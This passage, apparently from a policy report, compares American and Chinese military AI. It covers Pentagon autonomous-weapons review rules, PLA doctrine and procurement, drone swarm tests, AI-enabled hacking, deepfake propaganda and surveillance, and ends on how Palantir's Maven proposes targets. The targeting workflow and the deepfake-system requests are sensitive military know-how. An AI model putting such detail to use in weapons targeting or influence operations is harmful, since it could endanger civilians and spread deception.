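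Vague terms can also do harm that a narrow, precise prohibition would not. Suppose a contract forbids "lethal autonomous warfare" and an officer wants software to rank targets for a person to approve. Most readers would think the contract allows this. But if the person has only a few seconds to approve each target, a cautious military lawyer might disagree, and the unit might give up the idea or wait weeks for an answer. Cases like this are the best argument for Michael's complaint about exceptions. Clearer definitions would reduce the problem without removing the prohibition.

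The Pentagon could gather better evidence by counting the proposals that its lawyers rejected because of a supplier's terms and recording whether another model later did the same work. It could also compare the accuracy and speed of its systems before and after it removed Claude. Congress could ask for these records in a classified setting, along with the restrictions in force in 2024 and 2025.

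## Is China's military less restricted?

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) faces fewer limits from its suppliers than the American military does. It is much less clear whether the PLA's own rules on AI are looser, because it publishes little about them. The PLA also works under political constraints that American commanders don't face, and Chinese specialists describe technical obstacles that government orders can't remove.

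American officials seldom separate these questions. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, asserts that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Its public text gives no evidence for this.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and last revised it in January 2023. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has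 lacked a clear definition.

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before units receive it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third reviewer at the first stage is the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. The reviewers check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or request instructions from an operator. By the second review, the weapon's performance must have been tested under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

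Many systems never reach these officials. The rules apply to some typical cases as follows:

| System | Senior review under the directive |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a ship an operator chose | No, because a person selected the target |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | No, because local defence of this kind is exempt |
| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it recognises | Yes, before development and again before fielding |
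| An AI agent that attacks computer networks | No, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| Stand-alone software that ranks possible targets for an officer | No, because it is not a weapon system |

Michael's remark that the adversary "has no rules on this" was about cyber operations. The American directive doesn't apply to those either, although other American laws do. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent.

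Outsiders can't tell how much the directive slows work on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made the process clearer without adding major new limits.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one who cited the directive and said "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. An officer could satisfy it by deciding in advance where and for how long a drone may search for targets, and what kind it may attack, if the reviewers consider that enough human judgment.

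Trump's June memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how he would protect American and allied troops if a quick rewrite shortened testing or limited human judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a narrower revision, mainly because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

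Congress could take part of the decision away from the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. As Liang describes it, the bill would also require records of how systems select targets, set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from making nuclear launch decisions. The House committee's version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon. The Senate text would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check these weapons, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

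### Human command in the PLA

The PLA may have an internal equivalent of the directive, but outsiders have little information for comparing the two. Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and had deliberately kept its definitions vague. China also takes positions on autonomous weapons in international talks, but Chinese officers can't learn from these which weapons need approval.

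The fullest public record of the PLA's attitude comes from its official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim looked for Chinese phrases that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, in operations that use AI. The number of articles containing such phrases rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

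Much of that rise reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, which went from 967 to 2,513 articles a year over the same period. Articles affirming human command rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 for every 100 on AI. Lim also warns that a keyword search measures how often the newspaper uses a framing and can't replace a close reading of each article.

The newspaper makes a practical case for human command, arguing that software can sort sensor data and propose options, but only a commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. This doesn't rule out autonomous weapons. Articles describe commanders gradually giving machines limited freedom of action while keeping the authority to intervene. The Pentagon's directive is compatible with this arrangement, so the two militaries are closer on the general principle than American officials suggest.

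The American principle is set out in a public document that names reviewers, requires tests and provides a waiver procedure, whereas a newspaper article doesn't bind anyone in that way. The *PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, through which the Party commands the armed forces, so Lim treats its articles as evidence of the institution's public commitments. They don't show what officers believe or would do in combat.

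### What Chinese companies can refuse

Elly Rostoum writes in an article for CEPA that Chinese firms cannot legally refuse defence work, but names no statute. Western commentators most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Its Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, which more obviously covers handing over data than building a weapon. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 applies more directly to industry because it requires companies to carry out military tasks the state assigns them, but mainly once the state has ordered a mobilisation.

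Neither law clearly requires a company to accept every PLA contract in peacetime, and the United States also has compulsory powers, such as the Defense Production Act. The larger difference is in what a company can do when the government pressures it. Anthropic sued the US government and won in one court, whereas a Chinese company that publicly fought the defence ministry would have to rely on courts that answer to the Party.

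Some Chinese companies have formally limited military use of their products. DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for its V3 model prohibited military use "in any way", but a month later the company released its R1 model under a standard open-source licence with no such condition. In April 2022 the drone maker DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine, saying it wanted to keep people from using its drones in combat. Neither example shows a company refusing to work with the PLA without being punished, which is the evidence needed to counter the American view.

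Such a refusal might also go unnoticed. The PLA advertises many of its contracts, so a company that dislikes the work can choose not to bid, and outsiders wouldn't know whether its managers objected or just saw no profit. Even an explicit ban would do little to limit the PLA's use of an open-weight model, because the developer can't see or stop what the PLA does with its copy.

The claim that China's military faces fewer vendor restrictions is largely right. There is no known Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. This helps China only to the extent that American vendors' limits hold back the United States, and the documented effect of those limits is small.

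### Party control, censorship and secrecy

China's military has its own restrictions, which come from its place in the political system. Political officers share authority with commanders throughout the force, which protects the leadership from a disloyal army but can slow decisions. If an officer must wait half an hour for permission from two levels above to fire on an enemy ship, software that finds the ship in one minute instead of two barely helps.

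The PLA uses the term "five incapables" for officers' trouble in acting independently: judging a situation, understanding what higher authorities intend, making operational decisions, deploying forces and handling the unexpected. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) describe these as a long-standing concern to which AI adds further difficulties. Officers who have trouble making decisions alone may also find it hard to reject a bad recommendation from a computer.

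China's political censorship rules restrict what AI models may generate, and some penalise content that defames the PLA. A model trained to avoid sensitive subjects could be poor at analysing public opinion in Taiwan, for example. But Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable". They suggest that the PLA may assume any system it uses already meets political requirements. The PLA could also retrain an open-weight model to discuss whatever its analysts need, so censorship may restrict it far less than it restricts Chinese chatbot companies.

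Secrecy may be a heavier burden, though its effect is harder to document. Training a targeting program takes recordings from many units, sensors and services. If each unit keeps its records secret from the others, developers have less data to work with. Chinese researchers complain about badly integrated data, but incompatible equipment could cause this as easily as secrecy. The Pentagon also has trouble getting its offices to share data.

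### What Chinese specialists say is holding the PLA back

Two American studies of Chinese-language writing give the best view of these obstacles. For the CSET study, Bresnick read 130 journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry employees wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The RAND team reviewed officers' public statements and more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers with links to the PLA.

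The writers Bresnick studied generally expected AI to help China catch up with or overtake the United States, but many also worried that the PLA was behind. Their worry is a useful corrective to American fears, though it predates the current generation of AI models. In April 2026, Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University told Defense News that Chinese academic writing was still frank about China's inability to close the overall gap for now (*Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Yi called the official attitude to military AI cautious.

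Both studies describe problems with the PLA's data. The writers Bresnick cites were concerned about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses data, and about the quality of Chinese sensors. RAND's sources say that there are few recordings for training underwater detection systems and too little real data on complex air combat. Chinese researchers propose recording more exercises, standardising measurements across systems, building models that need fewer examples, and generating artificial data. Artificial data is of limited use to an army that has not fought since the 1970s, because a simulated American submarine behaves as Chinese programmers think it would, and a model trained on it also learns their mistakes.

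Many of the same specialists doubt that commanders could trust the results. Bresnick found authors who feared that unreliable AI would hit friendly forces, kill civilians, or start or escalate a war. The later articles discuss fabricated answers and what PLA writers call "information cocoons", in which officers see only information that the software has filtered for them. Some authors worry that AI will make mistakes so unlike human ones that nobody will think to check for them.

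The studies differ on escalation. Wang and colleagues found little discussion in the newer articles of escalation or the danger that people could lose control of an AI system. PLA writers may have become less worried, or less willing to express concern. The difference may also come from the samples, because most of the 59 papers in Bresnick's study came from outside the PLA, while RAND chose publications connected to it. One of RAND's examples warns that autonomous weapons could make war more likely, but the warning concerns a "hegemonic country", evidently the United States.

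The newer writing focuses more on officers' skills. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that an AI model cannot take responsibility, so its users must ask it suitable questions, know its limits and decide in advance who is accountable. Others propose standard courses, or sending officers to work on large civilian projects that use AI. American writers on military AI also call for better training, so the need for it alone doesn't show that the PLA is behind.

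Chinese experts wrote in Chinese journals that the PLA's technical standards and its testing and evaluation were not robust enough. Hegseth, by contrast, complains that American testing holds back new systems. A force with weak testing is less restricted in one sense, since fewer people can stop a new weapon. But its commanders also know less about which weapons work, and the Chinese experts regard that as a handicap.

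Both groups of authors worried about networks. AI that combines information from ships, aircraft and satellites is useless if the links between them fail, and Bresnick's authors doubted that the PLA could keep its communications running in an intense war. RAND's sources also worried about software backdoors, false signals and maps that could fool an AI system, and attacks on the computing centres and power plants it relies on.

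These articles are evidence of what specialists perceive, and they may overstate or understate the PLA's problems. Engineers who want funding for sensors have a motive to call existing ones inadequate, while authors who fear censorship have a motive to leave out the worst problems. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick counted recommendations as signs of weakness, but an author can recommend better radar for an army whose radar is already good. Neither study can establish what PLA units do in practice. For faster combat decisions and cooperation among many machines, though, Wang and colleagues found conceptual discussion but no concrete applications, although the PLA may have kept some successes secret.

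### Distrust of officers

Xi Jinping's purge of the high command could change how the PLA uses AI, but it's hard to say in which direction. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who headed its Joint Staff Department. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are now gone, leaving Xi and one career disciplinary officer who has never commanded troops in the field.

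Lim sees a contradiction in the *PLA Daily* insisting that experienced commanders are irreplaceable while Xi is removing them. In Lim's view, the purges reflect distrust of human commanders, and the turn to AI reflects a hope that machines can make up for them. The promise of human command would then be harder to keep, because a newly promoted officer with little experience and much to fear may find it safest to do what the software recommends. Bresnick told Defense News that the PLA's leaders value AI decision-making because most of their people have never been in battle.

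Distrust could also make China's leaders less willing to adopt AI. A leader who suspects his generals has reason to suspect the software their departments bought, especially when PLA researchers warn of backdoors. Officers also supply much of the information that military AI depends on. If they exaggerate their units' readiness, a planning program will base its plans on those exaggerations. A drone that chooses its own targets also gives the officer who launches it a power that headquarters can't easily take back.

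Xi's distrust may therefore favour software that helps a small, trusted staff plan operations and monitor units, but count against giving field commanders weapons that can act without contacting headquarters. Lim's evidence fits this pattern but can't establish it, since a newspaper's articles about command don't show who may activate which weapon.

### Brakes or talk

One reading is that China would abandon its caution in a crisis. The doctrine of human command already allows for machines that act with little supervision, and no public procedure prevents the PLA from extending it. In a war over Taiwan, American jamming might cut the links between commanders and drones. The PLA would then have to let the drones act alone or do without them, and years of cautious newspaper articles would probably not determine its choice.

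The other reading is that the restrictions are real because they serve the Party's interests. Xi could want the final say over the use of force without sharing Western ethical concerns. His leadership has removed most of its own high command to secure its authority, so it is unlikely to casually give that authority to a machine.

The first reading is more convincing for rules and the second for control at the top, but neither applies to the technical obstacles. Beijing can quickly suspend testing requirements or doctrine, but doing so would not supply combat data or make a jammed radio link work. In an emergency, the PLA might well field AI with fewer checks than the United States would accept and find that the AI performs badly.

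The United States could also relax its rules. The directive allows waivers for urgent need, and Hegseth already tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Paparo and Ernst may be right that China would show less restraint in a war, but the public record doesn't establish it. Better evidence would come from exercises in which Chinese units lose contact with their drones, or from purchase documents that specify when an operator must be able to stop a weapon.

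## What China's military and government buy and use

The PLA has sought AI from companies and universities for almost every kind of military work, and it published more contract awards in 2024 than in 2023. There is much less evidence that its units use what they bought. The clearest cases of regular use are drone reconnaissance flights, which need little AI, and hacking and online propaganda by groups linked to the Chinese state. In civil government, AI surveillance is routine. Local governments have also quickly installed language models, but there are no good public figures on how much officials use them.

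### What the PLA asked for

Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to select their 9,000 requests. They counted a request as AI-related if it supported AI or autonomous technology, so the collection includes data storage, virtual reality equipment and factory robots. They then read a large share of the requests themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting. They left most robots and self-driving vehicles for later studies. They didn't count requests by purpose, because many were vague or had several purposes. Their study is therefore a better guide to the range of things the PLA wants than to the amount of each.

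Some requests were for decision-support systems that would follow events around the world, using news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters. At least one of these systems would also help commanders plan a response. Other systems would work closer to the fighting, for example by passing information from reconnaissance units to weapons. Only one known PLA request was for the system to control more than 80 aircraft at once.

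American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. Much of this work is combining data from different sensors. A radar satellite can detect a ship through cloud but may not reveal what kind of ship it is, while a drone's camera may reveal the kind but cover little of the sea. Software that combines their data has to work out whether both detected the same ship, because a mistake could lead a missile to hit a tanker instead of a destroyer.

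Many requests concerned the sea, where the PLA would meet American ships and submarines in a war over Taiwan. The PLA wanted software that recognises submarines by their sound, helps torpedoes home in on targets and builds three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. It also wanted data on ordinary ocean noise, salinity and temperature, which affect how well sonar works. For space, it asked for tools to track satellites, work out which way they are pointing and detect unexpected changes in their orbits. Probasco and colleagues are cautious about the space requests because the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object a sensor detects, and some of the "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital calculations without AI.

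The PLA's requests for AI can be evidence of weakness as well as ambition. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of the PLA's readiness for war, calls submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy. It also says the PLA could have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and attacking unplanned targets. The PLA has asked for AI that would help with both problems. If the software works, it will reduce them, but the requests show only that the PLA wanted help.

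Other requests concerned psychological warfare. One was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Operators could search this library, replace the faces and heads of people in videos, and generate artificial scenes with speech. According to an earlier Pentagon report quoted by DefenseScoop, Chinese military researchers complain that the PLA has too few people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to produce convincing foreign content, which helps explain the demand. The PLA also wants to detect other people's fakes. One buyer asked for four different detection models and three sets of test data.

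Many requests concerned the PLA's own bases and people. One was for more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Others were for software to recognise people wearing masks, recover deleted data from phones, or find signs of gambling in records from the payment apps WeChat and Alipay. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the phone searches would target soldiers, civilians or both.

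The cyber requests ranged from routine network maintenance to "honeypots", decoy systems that lure intruders so defenders can study them. One buyer wanted AI to test the strength of encryption methods, probably including one that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Such tests could help the PLA secure its own networks, but also read old Japanese messages it has stored.

Most of the budgets were small, and many requests required the supplier to finish within three to six months of signing. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out many ideas, doesn't expect most of them to succeed, and wants to find out quickly which ones do. Hegseth similarly wants the American military to learn fast. But a prototype that arrives after six months still has to run on a unit's networks, and soldiers have to learn to use it. The deadlines show how fast the PLA wants suppliers to work,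 but there is no comparable figure for how soon units start using the product.

Some of the PLA's rules also slow adoption. Many requests exclude companies that have operated for less than three years. The rule has exceptions, since the PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

### Who won the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. At least 3,789 companies and institutions bid, and 1,560 won contracts. The 2,090 notices that state a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract.

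The known contracts from two years come to less than 0.2 percent of China's defence spending in 2024 alone. The Department of War's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), estimates that spending at $304 billion to $377 billion. The PLA's real spending on AI must be higher than the contracts show, because the notices leave out classified work, and a single secret programme could cost more than all of these contracts together.

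McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 AI-related contract awards published by the PLA from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a rise of just over 20 percent, although they report 16 percent. The stated value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The comparison starts in May because some notices from early 2023 are missing. The PLA probably did buy more AI in 2024, but its offices may also have published more of their contracts or described ordinary software as AI.

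McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts:

| Type of supplier | Number of suppliers | Total stated value | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

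The companies in the middle row won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the money. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. Their full share may be larger, because the researchers did not classify companies that won only one contract, and those made up most of the 1,560 winners.

Some of these companies may be less independent than they look, because the researchers relied on the companies' own statements about who owns them. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and another for decision support. It had been a subsidiary of iFlytek, which helped build China's surveillance of Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in 2021, but its executives were among the new owners.

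The two suppliers that won the most contracts both belong to the state. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, and the conglomerate China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) won 90. Still, there may be real competition for the PLA's business. Private companies that appear as bidders in the notices win 61 percent of the time, and state-owned companies win 63 percent. But each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. Because lower-ranked bids are left out, these percentages are too high and can't establish that private companies get equal treatment.

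The contracts the researchers describe are mostly for research and development. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to develop a model that helps a swarm of underwater vehicles stay in formation. Tsinghua University was to build a "prototype system" in which several software agents work together, and Beijing University of Technology was to build a proof-of-concept device for drones that navigate as a group. One of the larger contracts, worth $5.1 million, was for a CETC institute in Nanjing to build a system for collecting and using large amounts of data.

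Neither CSET study follows a project from request to delivery. The researchers did not match the 2,857 awards to the 9,000 requests, so the two totals can't be used to calculate the share of requests the PLA filled. Even the PLA's own files might not reliably show what suppliers delivered. Jones and colleagues cite defective weapons, fabricated maintenance records and falsified proficiency reports as examples of how corruption could weaken the force. Similar corruption could lead an officer to report that a new AI system works in order to cover for a supplier.

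### What the PLA has tested and shown

On 20 January 2026 Chinese state television described a test in which one soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones. The National University of Defense Technology ran the test, according to the Asia Society newsletter *PLA Watch 14* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026). Software divides the work among the drones, which switch between scouting, distracting the enemy and attacking, so the soldier doesn't steer each one. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) also describes the broadcast as a report on a test. The university belongs to the PLA but isn't a combat unit, so the swarm was a prototype. Neither account gives figures on how well the swarm performed, such as how many drones found their targets or kept working under radio jamming.

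CETC claims to have solved the jamming problem. In March 2026, EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* reported a precision-strike test of a swarm controlled by one person. Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, quotes CETC engineers who said on state television that the drones can finish a mission together "even with zero signal". Hosford finds the claim somewhat more credible because civilian Chinese companies say similar things about their own drones. But those companies also want to sell drones, so their claims are weak support. One of them, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, advertises a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" for small attack drones, and Hosford thinks it is probably seeking PLA contracts.

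The Pentagon had a much lower opinion of Chinese systems a year earlier. It said the drones and other unmanned vehicles China was advertising in 2024 generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, control them remotely or give them extensive instructions. At that year's Zhuhai air show, exhibitors displayed truck-mounted drone launchers and a model of a fighter that would command its own escort of drones. The Pentagon described the AI in these systems as "aspirational" or "modest". If that assessment and the 2026 broadcasts are both accurate, Chinese swarms improved a great deal in little more than a year. But Chinese officials chose what the broadcasts showed, and none of these accounts is an independent test.

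PLA writers are still arguing for very large drone swarms. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) describes a March 2026 *PLA Daily* article that proposes them and cites Lanchester's square law. Under this law, a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers, so 200 drones would be four times as strong as 100 of the same quality. The law assumes that every drone can join the fight and find a target. Without good communications or autonomy, the advantage of numbers would be much smaller.

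The September 2025 parade in Beijing included the Hurricane 3000, a truck-mounted microwave weapon against drones. Its maker, the state-owned company Norinco, claims it can stop small drones and swarms from three kilometres away. Morris and colleagues don't mention AI when they describe it, so even if units have it, it is weak evidence about AI. Norinco had unveiled another vehicle in February 2025. According to The Week's *China vs USA war means PLA will deploy robot dog packs* (2025), it can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. There was no sign that a unit had received it.

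The Week also describes a DeepSeek-powered system that would assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. That speed doesn't make the assessments accurate. If the program misjudges how an American admiral would react, it will repeat the mistake in thousands of scenarios.

Exercises are better evidence than these displays because ordinary units take part. On 4 January 2026, state television showed a navy unit using missiles to defend itself against several waves of attack drones flying just above the sea. Morris and colleagues think the most important change is that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's annual training requirements instead of an occasional exercise. The Department of War also reports that AI and unmanned systems increasingly appear in Chinese exercises. However, the navy unit was practising shooting drones down, and the attacking drones may have flown by remote control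 or on fixed routes.

### What the PLA already uses

The PLA Rocket Force flies Tengden's TB-001 drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan, according to McFaul and colleagues. This is regular use of a drone, but it may involve little AI because a drone can fly such missions under remote control.

The evidence of AI in use is stronger for hacking and propaganda. The Department of War says that by 2024 hackers linked to the Chinese state had used AI to study foreign networks, help trick people into giving them access, and refine the commands they use during an intrusion. It also says that an online influence operation called Spamouflage almost certainly spread AI-generated content in Europe and Asia. In August 2024, Spamouflage accounts tried to spread a deepfake video that purported to show the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking illegal drugs. The operation has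 links to China's Ministry of Public Security, so it is evidence of AI use by the Chinese state more than by the PLA.

These uses are cheap, run on ordinary computers and do little harm when they fail, which may be why they came first. But outsiders are also more likely to discover them than a targeting program at a Chinese base, because hackers and propagandists leave traces on foreign networks. The PLA may therefore use more AI than outsiders can document.

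The Washington Times (2026) reports that Admiral Paparo, an American commander, told senators in April that the Chinese military was already using AI to increase its combat power. He presumably sees classified intelligence, but in the remarks the newspaper quotes, he talks about what the Chinese "see" in AI for targeting and strategic decisions and names no system or unit.

Most of the evidence that China's military uses DeepSeek's models comes from procurement documents. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) concludes from them that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek and other Chinese models. According to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025), Cheung analysed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025, not all of which Reuters could verify. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes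 requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and also concludes that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models.

That conclusion is more plausible for language models than for a new weapon. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a PLA office with suitable computers could be using one within days. How officers use them is much less clear. Cheung and Lau write that PLA experts want to build DeepSeek into the whole chain from sensors to commanders. An office that only uses it to summarise documents has also adopted it, but would gain much less.

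Patent applications show plans at an even earlier stage. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, found that the PLA had applied for patents on using generative AI to process satellite images and write intelligence reports. In another application, filed in December 2024, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on material from spies, intercepted signals and other sources. Chinese military researchers have also reportedly used American models to train defence systems (Baptista, 2026).

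The table gives the furthest stage that the public evidence supports for each item.

| Item | Furthest stage | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Control of more than 80 aircraft at once | Request | Whether anyone built it |
| Deepfake library in ten languages | Request | Whether anyone built it |
| Language model trained on secret intelligence | Patent application | Whether the institute trained it |
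| DeepSeek and similar models in PLA offices | Request, with use likely | Which tasks, and how often |
| One soldier with more than 200 drones | Prototype | Performance under jamming |
| CETC's 96-drone swarm | Prototype | Whether it works without a signal |
| Norinco's self-driving support vehicle | Prototype | Whether units have received it |
| Hurricane 3000 microwave weapon | Public display | Whether it is in service or uses AI |
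| Defence against waves of attack drones | Exercise | How much AI either side used |
| TB-001 reconnaissance flights | Regular use | How much the drone does by itself |
| AI in state-linked hacking and propaganda | Regular use | How much the PLA takes part |

The procurement records support the asymmetry claim if it means that China is trying many things quickly. They don't support the stronger claim that the PLA quickly puts AI into regular use, because only a few items are publicly known to have reached that stage, and none is a combat system that clearly depends on AI.

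### Language models in civil government

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the AI+ Initiative in a policy document in August 2025. The initiative covers public administration, among other areas. It mainly aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* argues that Beijing wants AI+ to modernise its system for keeping society stable, as well as to help the economy.

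Chinese local governments moved very quickly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* reports that within two months, ports and the governments of some of the largest cities, including Beijing, had embraced generative AI. A service centre in Liaoning province, where residents handle official paperwork, has also used DeepSeek. Cities could move this fast because the model is open-weight, so they didn't have to negotiate with the developer.

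The same freedom makes the number of installations a poor measure of adoption. A city can announce that it has DeepSeek after putting it on one server, and an official who wants to please Beijing has a reason to do so even if the staff prefer the old methods. According to the Jamestown Foundation, shortages of computing power and energy also limit use in many parts of the country. A poor county may have a model that answers slowly or can serve only a few people at a time.

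Central officials seem to have noticed the risk of waste. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, issued guidelines on large models in government. The agencies told officials to treat the models as assistants, guard against fabricated answers and avoid building duplicate systems. The warning suggests that duplication was already happening or was expected, but it doesn't show how much there was.

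Chinese officials could fairly easily collect better measures. They could count how many employees use a model each week, how many enquiries it settles without further help, and how often someone has to correct it. They could also compare how long a permit takes before and after a city installs a model. The spread of DeepSeek shows that Chinese local governments can install a new technology quickly, but without figures like these it doesn't show that residents get better or faster service.

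### Surveillance

AI surveillance is much better established. Probasco and colleagues write that most large Chinese cities, if not all, are full of cameras that can recognise people by their faces or the way they walk. The police use them for ordinary law enforcement as well as social control, and the most intrusive systems are in Tibet and Xinjiang. They also report that China has spent more on internal security than on defence in recent years. The central government's budget included only $32 billion for public security in 2024, according to the Department of War, but local governments pay for much of the rest.

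Language models can add to these systems by reading text and conversations on a large scale. VOA (2025), the American state broadcaster, reported in March that three Chinese security and surveillance companies, TopSec, QAX and NetEase, had announced they were integrating DeepSeek into their services. TopSec and QAX work directly for the government, and NetEase said the model would improve its censorship and surveillance. The companies have a commercial interest in promoting their services, so these announcements are better evidence of their plans than of what the integrations have achieved.

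Some Chinese cities also have a "city brain", a system that combines data from traffic, public services and the police. According to the Journal of Democracy, sharing such data between provinces helps the authorities with public security. The journal raises the possibility that language models could make these systems far more capable, but says China's ambitions have not gone that far yet.

China is very probably ahead of the United States in adopting AI for surveillance, partly because American law and public opinion would not allow much of it. This lead is of limited use to the Chinese military. Police cameras hang in known places and the police have photographs of almost everyone who walks past, whereas enemy warships move, hide and jam sensors. Street cameras also cannot supply the military data that China is missing. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's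 army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA lacks many of the datasets it would need, such as secret images of foreign weapons and the electronic signatures of their radars.

The overlap is greatest where the PLA does police work. The PLA needs to recognise visitors and vehicles at its bases, and one request was for visitor terminals that exchange data with police networks in real time. Another was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, where there is evidence that the PLA supplies technology to police and local officials. In a war over Taiwan, the same tools could help the PLA control an occupied population, but they would do little to help its ships cross the strait.

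## What the US military and government buy and use

The US military regularly uses AI to help find targets in war and do office work. For both uses, the public evidence about the PLA consists mostly of requests to suppliers. The American record with drones is weaker. The Pentagon missed the deadline for its best-known autonomous drone programme, and its large swarms, like China's, are still prototypes. Civilian agencies can buy leading models very cheaply, but official figures only give the number of their AI projects, not how much people use those projects.

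The four stages used for China also apply here: request, prototype, exercise and regular use. The American evidence is better because officials say more and commanders have used the systems in war. But most of the figures come from officials and contractors who want to show success.

### How Maven proposes targets

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main AI software that American commanders use to plan and direct attacks. It grew out of Project Maven, the programme that Google left in 2018. A guide from a Washington research institute, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, describes how users get from sensor data to a strike:

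1. The software collects data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and other sources, and shows it on a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and video for objects such as vehicles. They label each possible target and put a yellow box around it on the user's screen.
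3. A person checks the label.
4. When the user selects a target, the software finds weapons that could strike it and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user chooses one and orders the strike in the same program.
6. Drones or satellites watch the target, and the user judges whether the strike worked.

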